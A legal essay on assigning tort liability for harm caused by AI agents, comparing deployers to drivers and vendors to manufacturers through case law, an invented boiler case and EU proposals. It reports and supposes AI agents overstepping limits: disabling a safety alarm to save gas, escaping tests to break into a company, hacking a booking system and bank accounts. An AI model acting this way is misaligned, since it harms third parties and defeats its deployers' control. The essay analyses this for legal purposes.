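# Operator or Manufacturer: How the Law Should Treat a Company Whose AI Agent Causes Harm

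## The question and the law behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through tools, accounts or machines, without a person approving each step. Some agents book travel, write software or adjust heating systems. When an agent injures somebody or damages property, the victim cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The victim has to sue a company or person behind it. In a road accident, such a company may resemble the driver, who is liable for careless driving, or the manufacturer of a defective car part, who is liable for the defect.

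### Three defendants in one crash

Suppose a car fails to stop at a traffic light and hits the car in front. A person injured in the crash can sue the driver, the carmaker and the company that supplied the brakes, and can name all three in one complaint. To win against the driver, the victim must prove careless driving, such as looking at a phone. To win against the carmaker or the brake supplier, the victim must prove that its product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. How careful the manufacturer was usually makes no difference to such a claim, according to Justia's *Auto Defects Leading to Products Liability Lawsuits*, a guide for people hurt in crashes. The driver can try to avoid liability by showing that a defect, rather than bad driving, caused the collision.

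Two decisions of the California Supreme Court, both written by Roger Traynor, show how this works when brakes fail. Traynor (1968), in *Maloney v. Rath*, considered the driver's liability. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled up behind a stationary car. A mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and had fitted a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel until it ruptured. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault. Traynor refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures and accepted that Rath had not been careless, but he held her liable because the duty to maintain brakes is "nondelegable". An owner can pay a mechanic to do the work but must still answer to the victim if the mechanic does it negligently. Traynor reasoned that the owner gets the main benefit of the car, chooses the mechanic, can demand repayment from the mechanic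 and can insure against the loss. The rule still requires somebody to have been negligent, so it would have given the victim nothing if the hose had burst despite everyone's reasonable care.

Carmakers face a stricter rule. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (Traynor, 1964), a Ford about six weeks old pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a light post. An expert believed that the brakes had applied themselves because a hydraulic piston had not retracted far enough, but the collision had damaged the car too badly for anyone to check how the part had been installed. Traynor held that the plaintiffs could prove a defect by circumstantial evidence, and that Ford could not escape liability by tracing the defect to a supplier's component or to something its dealer had failed to do. The dealer was strictly liable too, whatever its sales contract said about warranties.

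A brake supplier has more room to defend itself. Under Ohio law, as summarised in Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*, a component maker is liable for a defect in the finished product only if the component itself is defective or dangerous, or if the maker assembled the product or took a substantial part in designing it. A supplier of sound brakes would normally not be liable if the carmaker fitted them to a vehicle that was too heavy for them.

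### The law of torts

All these claims belong to tort law, the rules that let people seek a remedy for harm that others have wrongfully caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that in the United States this is mostly state law, and that judges, rather than legislatures, developed many of its principles case by case. Courts in two states may well reach different answers on AI agents as a result.

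Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. A plaintiff has to prove four elements. First, the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, as motorists do to pedestrians and other drivers. Second, the defendant breached that duty. Third, the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, ordinarily personal injury or damage to property. Fourth, the breach caused the damage, meaning that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the two were closely enough connected for the defendant to have reasonably anticipated it. The Congressional Research Service adds that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. This limits claims over software agents, since much of the damage they can do is to people's businesses.

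Strict liability is liability without proof that the defendant was careless. Its best-known form is product liability, under which makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by defective products. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was a commercial seller and sold the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. A defect is a flaw in how a product was made, designed or explained that makes it less safe than the law requires. These three categories of defect come from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, which the teaching site Open Casebook reproduces. Liability for defective design is less strict than the term suggests, because the tests for such a defect often come close to negligence.

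Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, the employer may have to pay, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employer is ordinarily not liable for what employees do outside the scope of their employment.

The car helped to produce this body of law. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts that in the nineteenth century an injured person could generally sue only a party with whom they had a contract. A dealer could sue the carmaker, but a driver or a pedestrian could not. In the early twentieth century, the New York decision in *MacPherson v. Buick* allowed people who had no contract with a carmaker to sue it for negligence. Strict liability followed around the middle of the century, when ordinary buyers could no longer understand how mass-produced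 goods were made.

The division of liability between driver and manufacturer can also change. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) observe that the legal analysis of a collision typically begins with the driver's care. They expect the analysis to shift towards the design of the vehicle and its algorithms as software takes over more of the driving.

### Developer, integrator, deployer and user

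Several parties are usually involved in building and using an AI agent. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The integrator builds an agent product around a model by adding tools, instructions and safeguards. The deployer puts the agent into operation under its own authority. The user is the person who gives the agent tasks, often an employee or customer of the deployer.

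Legal writing often leaves out the integrator. Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes the usual picture as a chain: a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. The market is more complicated. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) found that companies selling agent services largely obtain their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. Weil and colleagues had expected many intermediary firms to buy from a handful of developers, so that one model's failure could affect many products at once. Srinivasan objects to the chain because several agents from different providers now work together, which makes it hard to trace a harmful act to any one of them.

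One company can hold several of these roles, so the phrase "the company that deploys the agent" is ambiguous. It can mean a business that bought an agent, had no hand in its design and has little means of inspecting the model, or it can mean a laboratory running its own model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the agent incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed between 21 July and 4 August 2026 all arose in cybersecurity evaluations rather than in ordinary commercial use.

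A product-liability claim needs a seller, and neither a business that only uses an agent nor a laboratory that tests one in-house has sold it. If the business bought the agent, the victim can still bring that claim against the vendor. If the laboratory was testing its own model, there may be no sale, and the victim would probably have to rely on negligence. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected lawsuits over escaped agents to be based on negligence. But the laboratory both designed and ran the agent, so it would have no supplier to blame.

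### A boiler, an agent and a tenant

In this invented case, a property manager wants to lower the heating bills for an apartment building it runs. It buys an AI agent from a software vendor, which built it on a laboratory's model. An employee of the property manager tells the agent to use less gas. The boiler has an alarm that shuts it down when the pressure gets too high, and each restart burns extra gas, so the agent disables the alarm. Some weeks later the boiler overheats, and escaping steam burns a tenant.

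The tenant did not buy the agent, choose it or give it instructions. That does not bar her from a product claim, since product liability covers injury to third parties as well as buyers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* explains. Her position resembles that of the person in the front car, and the most natural pairing of defendants looks like this:

| In the crash | In the boiler case | What the victim must prove |
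|---|---|---|
| Driver | Property manager (deployer) | Careless use or supervision of the agent caused the injury |
| Carmaker | Software vendor (integrator) | The agent was defective when sold, and the defect caused the injury |
| Brake supplier | Laboratory (developer) | The model was itself defective, or the laboratory took a substantial part in designing a defective agent, and the defect caused the injury |

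The pairing is debatable. A vendor that hosts the agent and monitors its work is closer to driving a car than to selling one. The tenant could also accuse the vendor or the laboratory of negligence, as the plaintiffs in *Vandermark* accused Ford of both negligence and selling a defective car.

If the chance of such an accident without precautions is 0.1% per building per year, and each accident causes a $5 million loss, the expected loss is 0.001 × $5,000,000, or $5,000 per building per year. A precaution that removed the risk entirely would be worth buying at any price below $5,000 per building per year.

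### Why the question became pressing in 2026

During 2026 agents gained wider access to websites, accounts and other systems, and some of them misused it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These events also matter legally, because a company cannot easily call a harm unforeseeable once it has happened to others. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said that proving foresight "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

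The Trump administration has argued for relying on lawsuits rather than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that American law leaves open whether the model's maker or its business customer is at fault. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups that sued five AI companies in November want a judge to stop new models. This large suit will not settle the question of fault, because it is not about who should compensate a victim.

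### What depends on the answer

Lawyers disagree about how large the gap is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for harms from AI products. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps, especially for developers. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in the Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". These views conflict less than they seem to. The tools exist, but a victim has a negligence claim only if somebody was careless, and an agent may do harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

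The choice of comparison first affects what the tenant must prove. If she treats the property manager as a driver, she must show what a careful manager would have done and that doing so would have kept the alarm on. If she treats the vendor as a maker, she doesn't have to prove anything about the vendor's conduct, but she must show that something was wrong with the agent. Neither is easy to prove. Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a victim may be unable to tell whether harm came from substandard development or from the imperfections that remain even in a good system.

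The companies also hold most of the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing records are not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts need not always look inside the system, because the circumstances alone may be enough, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That is close to Traynor's reasoning about the wrecked Ford. The EU's new product-liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, will give European victims more explicit help. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive treats software and AI as products and presumes a defect when a company does not disclose evidence. In the United States, whether software is a product or a service remains unsettled.

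The comparison also determines which company the tenant can pursue. A court that sees an operator will look to the property manager, while one that sees a defective product will look to the vendor and perhaps the laboratory. This matters a great deal if one of them is insolvent or abroad. In *Vandermark*, Traynor defended holding the dealer liable alongside the manufacturer partly because the dealer might be the only one the victim could reach, and the two businesses could divide the cost between themselves afterwards. AI companies can also divide the cost, through indemnities and liability caps. But contract is less useful for victims who are not party to it, as the Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* observes, and the tenant never signed the vendor's or the laboratory's terms.

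Each defendant will answer differently. The property manager can say that it took reasonable care, although *Maloney* suggests that this may not be enough if a court finds that the manager could not hand its safety duties to a contractor. Proving care does not help a vendor facing a strict claim, so the vendor will deny that the agent was defective, argue that it supplied a service, or say that the property manager altered the settings. The laboratory can say that its model was sound and that the vendor gave the agent too much access. All of them may blame the tenant if she heard the boiler banging and ignored it. Depending on the state, her own fault may reduce her award or, past a certain share, end her claim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) calls this sudden cutoff a liability cliff.

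These rules shape behaviour before anyone gets hurt. Herbosch starts from the premise that a company may skip a precaution if it costs more than the liability claims it would avert. If proof is so difficult that only one injured tenant in five recovers anything, the $5,000 expected loss produces an expected liability of only $1,000 per building per year. A safeguard that costs more than that no longer saves the company money, even though safeguards costing up to $5,000 would still be worth having. Who is liable matters for the same reason. A property manager that expects to pay will keep the agent away from the alarm, a vendor can block access to alarms in every building it serves, and a laboratory can train the model to leave safety devices alone.

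Herbosch would place most of the burden on developers, who are generally best able to reduce the risk, but would hold users responsible when they understand the dangers and go ahead anyway. But Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though the industry has barely settled what counts as reasonable practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

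## What makes a company the operator of an AI agent

The operator of a system is the person or company that the law treats as controlling it while it is in use. The driver of a car is plainly an operator. The property manager in the boiler case is harder to classify, because it gave the agent a goal and then left it to work unsupervised.

### The four parts of driving

A driver usually chooses where to go, steers and brakes, can stop at any time, and benefits from the trip. Because one person normally does all of this, courts rarely have to decide which part makes someone a driver. But these parts can be split between people. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and benefits from the trip without touching the controls. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop a car that a pupil is steering.

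The companies behind an agent divide these things between them. In the boiler case the division looks roughly like this:

| | Property manager (deployer) | Software vendor (integrator) | Laboratory (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Yes: "use less gas" | Only the range of tasks the product accepts | No |
| Moment-to-moment control | No | Partly, if it hosts and monitors the agent | No, though its training influences every step |
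| Power to stop | Yes, if it notices in time | Yes, if it hosts the agent | Only by cutting off the model |
| Benefit from the use | Lower gas bills | Subscription fees | Fees for use of the model |

The property manager also sets the agent's permissions when connecting it to the building's systems, a step with no close equivalent in driving. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach the alarm at all, and they restrict everything it does later without anyone having to watch.

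The power to stop is less useful to a deployer than to a driver, who is already watching the road and can see when to brake. The property manager could have cut off the agent's access on any day in the weeks before the accident, but nobody was checking, so nobody knew there was a reason to. Even good supervision helps only when the harm develops slowly. If an agent can delete a customer database in four seconds, it will finish before anyone reads the alert, so the deployer has to rely on permissions to prevent the harm.

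### Whether configuring an agent counts as controlling it

The case for treating deployers like drivers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls a risky activity owes care in running it.
2. A deployer controls an agent while the agent is in use.
3. A deployer therefore owes the kind of duty that a driver owes.

The first premise is close to settled law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law imposes on everyone a general duty of reasonable care toward anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The paper is about developers, but a general duty covers deployers too. The duty does not depend on control, since a person can owe it simply by creating a risk. But control determines what the duty requires, because the law can only expect people to take precautions that are within their power.

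The second premise is more doubtful, because nobody steers an agent step by step. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats it as a defining feature of modern AI that neither developers nor deployers entirely determine its behaviour in advance. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that advised the European Commission, took a similar view in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The group wrote that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone controls the details of its operation, and that a company that keeps updating the algorithms may have more influence than the person who switches the system on. It compared the driver of an autonomous vehicle to a passenger. If the property manager is in the same position, it has no more duty to watch the agent than a passenger has to watch the road.

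The usual reply is that a company controls an agent by configuring and monitoring it. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking for a new law, defines control this way, as any action that influences a system's operation and so affects how far it exposes other people to risk. By that definition, the property manager exercised control when it set the goal and gave the agent access to the boiler. The taxi comparison is also weak here, because a taxi passenger can leave the road to a licensed driver who is watching it and is liable for mistakes, while nobody was doing that job in the boiler room.

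The reply is sound, but Parliament's definition is so broad that the vendor and the laboratory would have control too. A more useful test ties control to the particular risk. Under that test, a company had control if it could have kept the agent away from the alarm with the settings and information it had. If the vendor's product had a setting that required approval for changes to safety equipment, the property manager controlled that risk. If the vendor gave every customer's agent full access to the boiler and offered no way to limit it, the property manager could only choose whether to use the product, and the vendor had most of the control.

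Deployers therefore owe a duty of care. While drivers typically breach theirs through a moment's inattention, deployers are more likely to do so in advance, by choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it access that the task does not need or arranging no supervision. The expert group proposed that operators should have corresponding duties to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. It also wanted producers to design and describe their products so that operators could fulfil these duties.

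Control can also pass from a company to the person giving instructions. In a copyright case recorded in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, a Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they controlled the act. The court accepted that a user could take over that control by provoking such an output, but not with a simple prompt. Copyright has its own rules, so the case is only an analogy, but it suggests that courts may distinguish between an employee who asks an agent to use less gas and one who tells it to disable the alarm.

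### When a missing precaution is negligent

A deployer that owes a duty of care may still have met it. The best-known account of breach comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if aboard he could have called for help in time to save the barge. Hand held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss, because it was fair to expect somebody on board during working hours in a crowded harbour.

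Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution when its burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent. In symbols, a precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice the burden has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss:

B < (P₀ × L) − (P₁ × L)

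Here P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

Suppose the property manager could have required an employee to approve every change to an alarm, at a cost of $2,000 per building per year. If approvals cut the annual probability of the $5 million accident from 0.1% to 0.02%, the expected annual loss falls from $5,000 to $1,000. The precaution costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000 of expected loss, so the manager was negligent not to require approval.

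Nobody will know these figures exactly, especially for a new technology, but the formula shows how precise the tenant's estimates must be. If approvals stop four accidents in five, they prevent more than $2,000 of expected loss whenever the chance of an accident without them exceeds 0.05% a year, so the tenant's expert only has to show that the risk was above that level. The property manager's expert might instead argue that approvals do not work well, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. If approvals stopped fewer than two accidents in five, they would prevent less than $2,000 of expected loss, and the manager would not have been negligent in omitting them.

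How well approvals work also affects causation. If they prevent four out of five such accidents, an approval would more likely than not have prevented this one, which meets the ordinary standard of proof in a civil case.

The formula also limits how much supervision a deployer owes. The approvals leave only $1,000 of expected loss, so paying somebody to watch the agent around the clock would cost far more than it could save. A tenant injured despite a sensible approval procedure would probably lose a negligence claim.

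Courts seldom do this calculation. A jury normally decides what a reasonable person would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that breaking a safety statute or ignoring an industry standard counts as strong evidence of negligence. If a local boiler code required a working alarm, the tenant could rely on the code and might never need to estimate an expected loss.

### Harm that nobody predicted

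Harm can be legally foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted that an agent would turn off an alarm to save gas. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, post office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were exploring, and the vapour exploded and badly burned one of them. The judges accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable, but they found for the boy because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of harm.

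Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. They argue that the developer could still be liable for failing to guard against this, since the hacking was at least arguably foreseeable.

What a company should foresee depends on what it knows or ought to know. A laboratory that has seen its models find harmful shortcuts in tests knows more about agents than a property manager does. But the property manager knows its boiler and should realise that a boiler without an alarm can burn people. It needs no knowledge of language models to see the danger in letting software change the alarm settings. A precaution can also work against causes that nobody has thought of. Requiring a person's approval for changes to those settings would protect the alarm whether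 the agent was trying to save gas, had misread a sensor or was following a hacker's instructions.

Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair or undesirable. The first deployer whose agent misbehaves in a new way may benefit from this, but later deployers will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as Calo pointed out.

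### The driver and the keeper

So far "driver" has meant somebody who is liable only for carelessness. German law also makes the vehicle's keeper liable, even if the keeper was not careless. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle for their own purposes and at their own expense, and who decides how it is used. This is often the owner but can be somebody who leases the car. Under the Road Traffic Act, drivers can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. Keepers must pay for deaths, injuries and property damage arising from the vehicle's operation, with narrow exceptions such as force majeure, an extraordinary outside event.

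If a car's brakes fail without warning, the rule in *Maloney v. Rath* lets a victim recover from the owner only if somebody, such as the mechanic, was negligent. A German keeper would have to pay even if everyone had maintained the brakes properly.

A deployer resembles a keeper more than a driver in that it decides what the agent is for and gets the benefit, but does not steer it. If the law treated deployers as keepers, the tenant could recover from the property manager even if the manager had required approvals. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a commentary for lawyers, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents. In the boiler case, approvals leave a risk of $1,000 a year, which tenants bear under negligence. Keeper liability would shift it to the property manager.

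The liability rule could change whether the property manager uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves $2,500 of gas per building per year and every tenant with a valid claim recovers in full. Under negligence, the property manager pays $2,000 for approvals and comes out $500 ahead. But tenants still face $1,000 of expected injuries, so the agent's total cost is $3,000, which is more than it saves. Under keeper liability, the property manager would face the whole $3,000 and would stop using the agent. The rule would not change its decision about approvals, which cost less than an expected liability of $5,000 under either rule.

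Applying strict liability to every agent would be hard to justify, though. Cars all pose similar dangers, and their keepers generally have to carry insurance. An agent that sorts email does not expose strangers to comparable danger.

### Europe's attempt to build a law around the operator

The 2019 expert group took motor vehicles as its model for AI liability. It reasoned that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar protection, whether the danger came from an ordinary car or a new technology. It would have limited strict liability to technologies that can typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly things that move in public places, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It thought smart home appliances would normally fall outside the rule. A heating agent probably would too, so the tenant would have to prove fault. The group would have shifted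 that burden to the operator where proving fault was disproportionately difficult.

The experts disagreed about whether strict liability should fall on the producer or on the technology's owner, user or keeper. Those who favoured the producer argued that malfunctions would replace human error as the main cause of accidents and that the producer could prevent them most cheaply. The other side argued that the owner or keeper decides when, where and why to use the technology and benefits directly from it, and that owners would end up paying for the producer's insurance through the purchase price. The group chose "operator" as a more flexible term for the person who controls the risk of operating the technology and benefits from its operation.

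An AI agent can have more than one operator. A frontend operator is the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential ongoing support. In the group's example of a privately owned autonomous car, the owner decides when and where to travel, while a company supplies navigation, updates the software and decides when the car needs maintenance. In the boiler case, the property manager is the frontend operator. The vendor would be a backend operator if it kept updating and supporting the agent, and the laboratory might be one if it ran the model on its own servers.

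The group proposed strict liability for whichever operator had more control over the risk. It rejected benefit as the deciding factor because it is so hard to measure. Control is not easy to measure either, and a victim might have to sue before finding out who had more of it. The group saw this problem and wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance, as some laws on self-driving vehicles now do.

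The European Parliament took up the idea in October 2020, adopting its resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It gave three main reasons for focusing on the operator. The operator controls a risk much as a car owner does, is often the first party a victim can identify, and may be impossible to sue successfully if the victim has to prove fault. Parliament differed from the experts on how to treat several operators. It would have let the victim recover the full amount from any of them, without having to work out who had more control. The operators could then have divided the cost according to how much control each had. A backend operator that already counted as the producer would generally have been liable under product-liability law instead.

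Under Parliament's proposal, an operator's liability would have depended on the system's risk. Operators of high-risk systems, which would have been named in an official list, would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of all other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. They could not have escaped liability by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

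If heating agents were not on the list, the property manager would have had to prove that it had taken care, which would have been hard after leaving the agent unmonitored for weeks. Parliament's approach would therefore have given the tenant much of the benefit of strict liability without imposing it, because she would no longer have needed evidence held by the company.

The European Commission took a more cautious approach in its draft *AI Liability Directive*, published in September 2022. Its stated aim was to give people harmed by AI the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's official history of the proposal. The draft did not make operators strictly liable and left that question to a later review. As the Parliament summarised it, claimants would still have had to prove fault, but in defined circumstances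 courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The defendant could then have tried to disprove the link.

Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under the wording reproduced by EU Monitor, a court would have presumed that a company that disobeyed such an order had breached the duty in question. On the same day, the Commission proposed to revise the EU's product-liability rules. Strict liability thus remained with the maker, and operators stayed under each member state's fault rules.

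This milder proposal also failed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the draft, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith. The American vice president, JD Vance, had recently criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part but that the draft's prospects were already poor. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that it would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

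Some lawmakers and governments tried to save the draft (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*), but the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. Virkkunen's argument has some force, since a directive leaves each country to write its own version. But withdrawing the draft does not unify the rules. The expert group had found that European countries already differed widely in how readily they impose liability without fault, and Parliament had asked for a directly binding regulation partly to avoid such differences. Tenants in Munich and Madrid must still bring claims against the deployer under their own country's law.

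### When a company answers for its AI's words

While legislators argued over operators, courts and tribunals began to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems told the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay the passenger about C$800.

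Munich's regional court went further in LG München I (2026), a ruling dated 28 May 2026 about an AI summary that Google had placed above its search results. When somebody searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection. The publisher complained to Google, which asked for more information. The publisher then went to court.

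German law treats a search engine that merely displays other people's pages as an indirect participant, which doesn't have to act until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the AI summary was Google's own statement, and that Google was directly responsible for it, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. Google could also have checked the summary against the pages it cited. Google argued that users know to verify AI answers, but the court replied that a user's ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an algorithm's output was mainly a business activity and did not express anybody's conviction.

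The ruling has limits. The court issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop repeating most of the disputed statements, and German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The court did not award damages. It also considered whether Google's duty to check a summary might arise only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

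*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that German courts are converging on the same position, and notes that the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But the courts may be less united, as the law firm SKW Schwarz found that the Munich ruling and another German decision took different approaches.

Schneier concludes from such cases that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them accordingly. Otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software. This is a good reason not to let a company disown its AI, but the argument is harder to apply to actions than to statements. Readers take a statement on a company's website as the company's own, and the words themselves do the damage. The tenant's burns resulted from a chain of events involving the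 model, the vendor's product, the property manager's settings and the boiler. Treating the agent as the property manager's own does not show how much each company contributed to the injury.

The Munich court's reasoning also depends on Google having both built the AI and offered it to the public. The property manager cannot influence the algorithms of an agent it bought, so the same reasoning would suggest that the vendor or the laboratory is responsible. *Moffatt* fits the property manager better, because the tribunal looked at what Air Canada had put on its website and did not ask who had built the chatbot.

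If a court did treat the agent's actions as the property manager's own, the tenant's case would be much easier. A company that deliberately switches off a pressure alarm to save gas has almost no defence, and the tenant would not need to prove anything about permissions or supervision. But neither decision goes that far. The Canadian tribunal still asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the Munich court only told Google to stop.

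## What makes an AI agent a defective product

A product claim focuses on what the vendor sold rather than how the property manager ran the agent. The tenant may have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, and then she has to identify a defect.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Liability for such a defect is fully strict, because the maker has to pay even if it inspected its bottles as carefully as possible.

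Software seldom fails this way, since its copies are normally identical. The boiler agent would have a manufacturing defect if the vendor had installed a corrupted file or accidentally left out a safeguard that its other customers received. If the agent was running as trained, a court would probably compare it with the vendor's other copies and find no difference. The tenant could try arguing that the court should instead compare the agent with the vendor's description of how it should behave. No vendor intends its agent to disable alarms, so the agent would fail that test. But the test would turn almost any accident, such as a car rolling over, into a manufacturing defect, because manufacturers don't intend their products to cause accidents.

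A product has a design defect when the maker built it as planned but the plan was unreasonably dangerous, so every copy has the defect. An agent that behaves badly while running as trained is usually best described as having a design defect. Its design includes the choice of model, the training, the standing instructions, and the default tools and permissions.

A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious. The vendor might not have explained that the agent could change any setting it could reach, including the alarm. The tenant would never have read such a warning, so her claim would depend on whether the property manager would have acted on it, for instance by restricting the agent's access. A maker also usually can't rely on a warning if it could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

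### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the predecessor of the current Restatement, adopted this test in 1965. In California, the jury considers how safely the product performed when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

This test favors the tenant, because nobody expects a heating agent to switch off a pressure alarm. The test is less helpful when people have no settled expectations, for example about how often an agent should misread an invoice. It can also reward makers for a bad reputation. If agents became notorious for disabling alarms, people would stop expecting them to be safe, and vendors would pass the test more easily.

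Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Courts consider how useful the product is, how likely and serious the injury was, whether users could have protected themselves, and whether the maker could have removed the danger without spoiling the product. In 1998 the Restatement (Third) added a requirement that the plaintiff identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk while keeping the benefits. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this stricter version, although most now use some form of risk-utility test. Even where the law does not require an alternative, a plaintiff who cannot suggest one will struggle to show that the danger was avoidable.

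California recognises both tests. Under its version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

### The missing lock

Suppose the vendor could have added a lock, a piece of ordinary software that blocks every command to a safety alarm, whatever the model tries to do. It costs $300 per building per year and cuts the expected loss from $5,000 to $500. The comparison is

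$300 < $5,000 − $500 = $4,500

The lock prevents $15 of expected loss for every dollar it costs, so an agent without it has a defective design.

The result doesn't depend on precise figures. If the lock stops nine accidents in ten, and each accident costs $5 million, it is worth having if the annual chance of an accident without it is more than about one in 15,000. The vendor would have to argue that the true risk was less than a fifteenth of the one in 1,000 assumed here.

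The vendor could argue instead that the property manager should have required an employee to approve changes to the alarm. In the earlier example, approvals left an expected loss of $1,000. If the lock still stopped nine in ten of the remaining accidents, it would save $900, three times its cost. The vendor could also object that a locked-out agent cannot silence a false alarm at night, so somebody must visit the building. That is a real disadvantage, and the visits should be counted in the lock's cost. But if they cost $600 a year, the lock's full cost would be $900, still far below $4,500.

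### Why a trained model is harder to judge

The lock is an easy case because it is outside the model. The case is harder if the tenant argues that the laboratory should have trained the model to leave safety devices alone. While an engineer can add a guard to a saw without changing the motor, training adjusts numerical values that the model uses across many tasks, so a change aimed at one behaviour can alter others.

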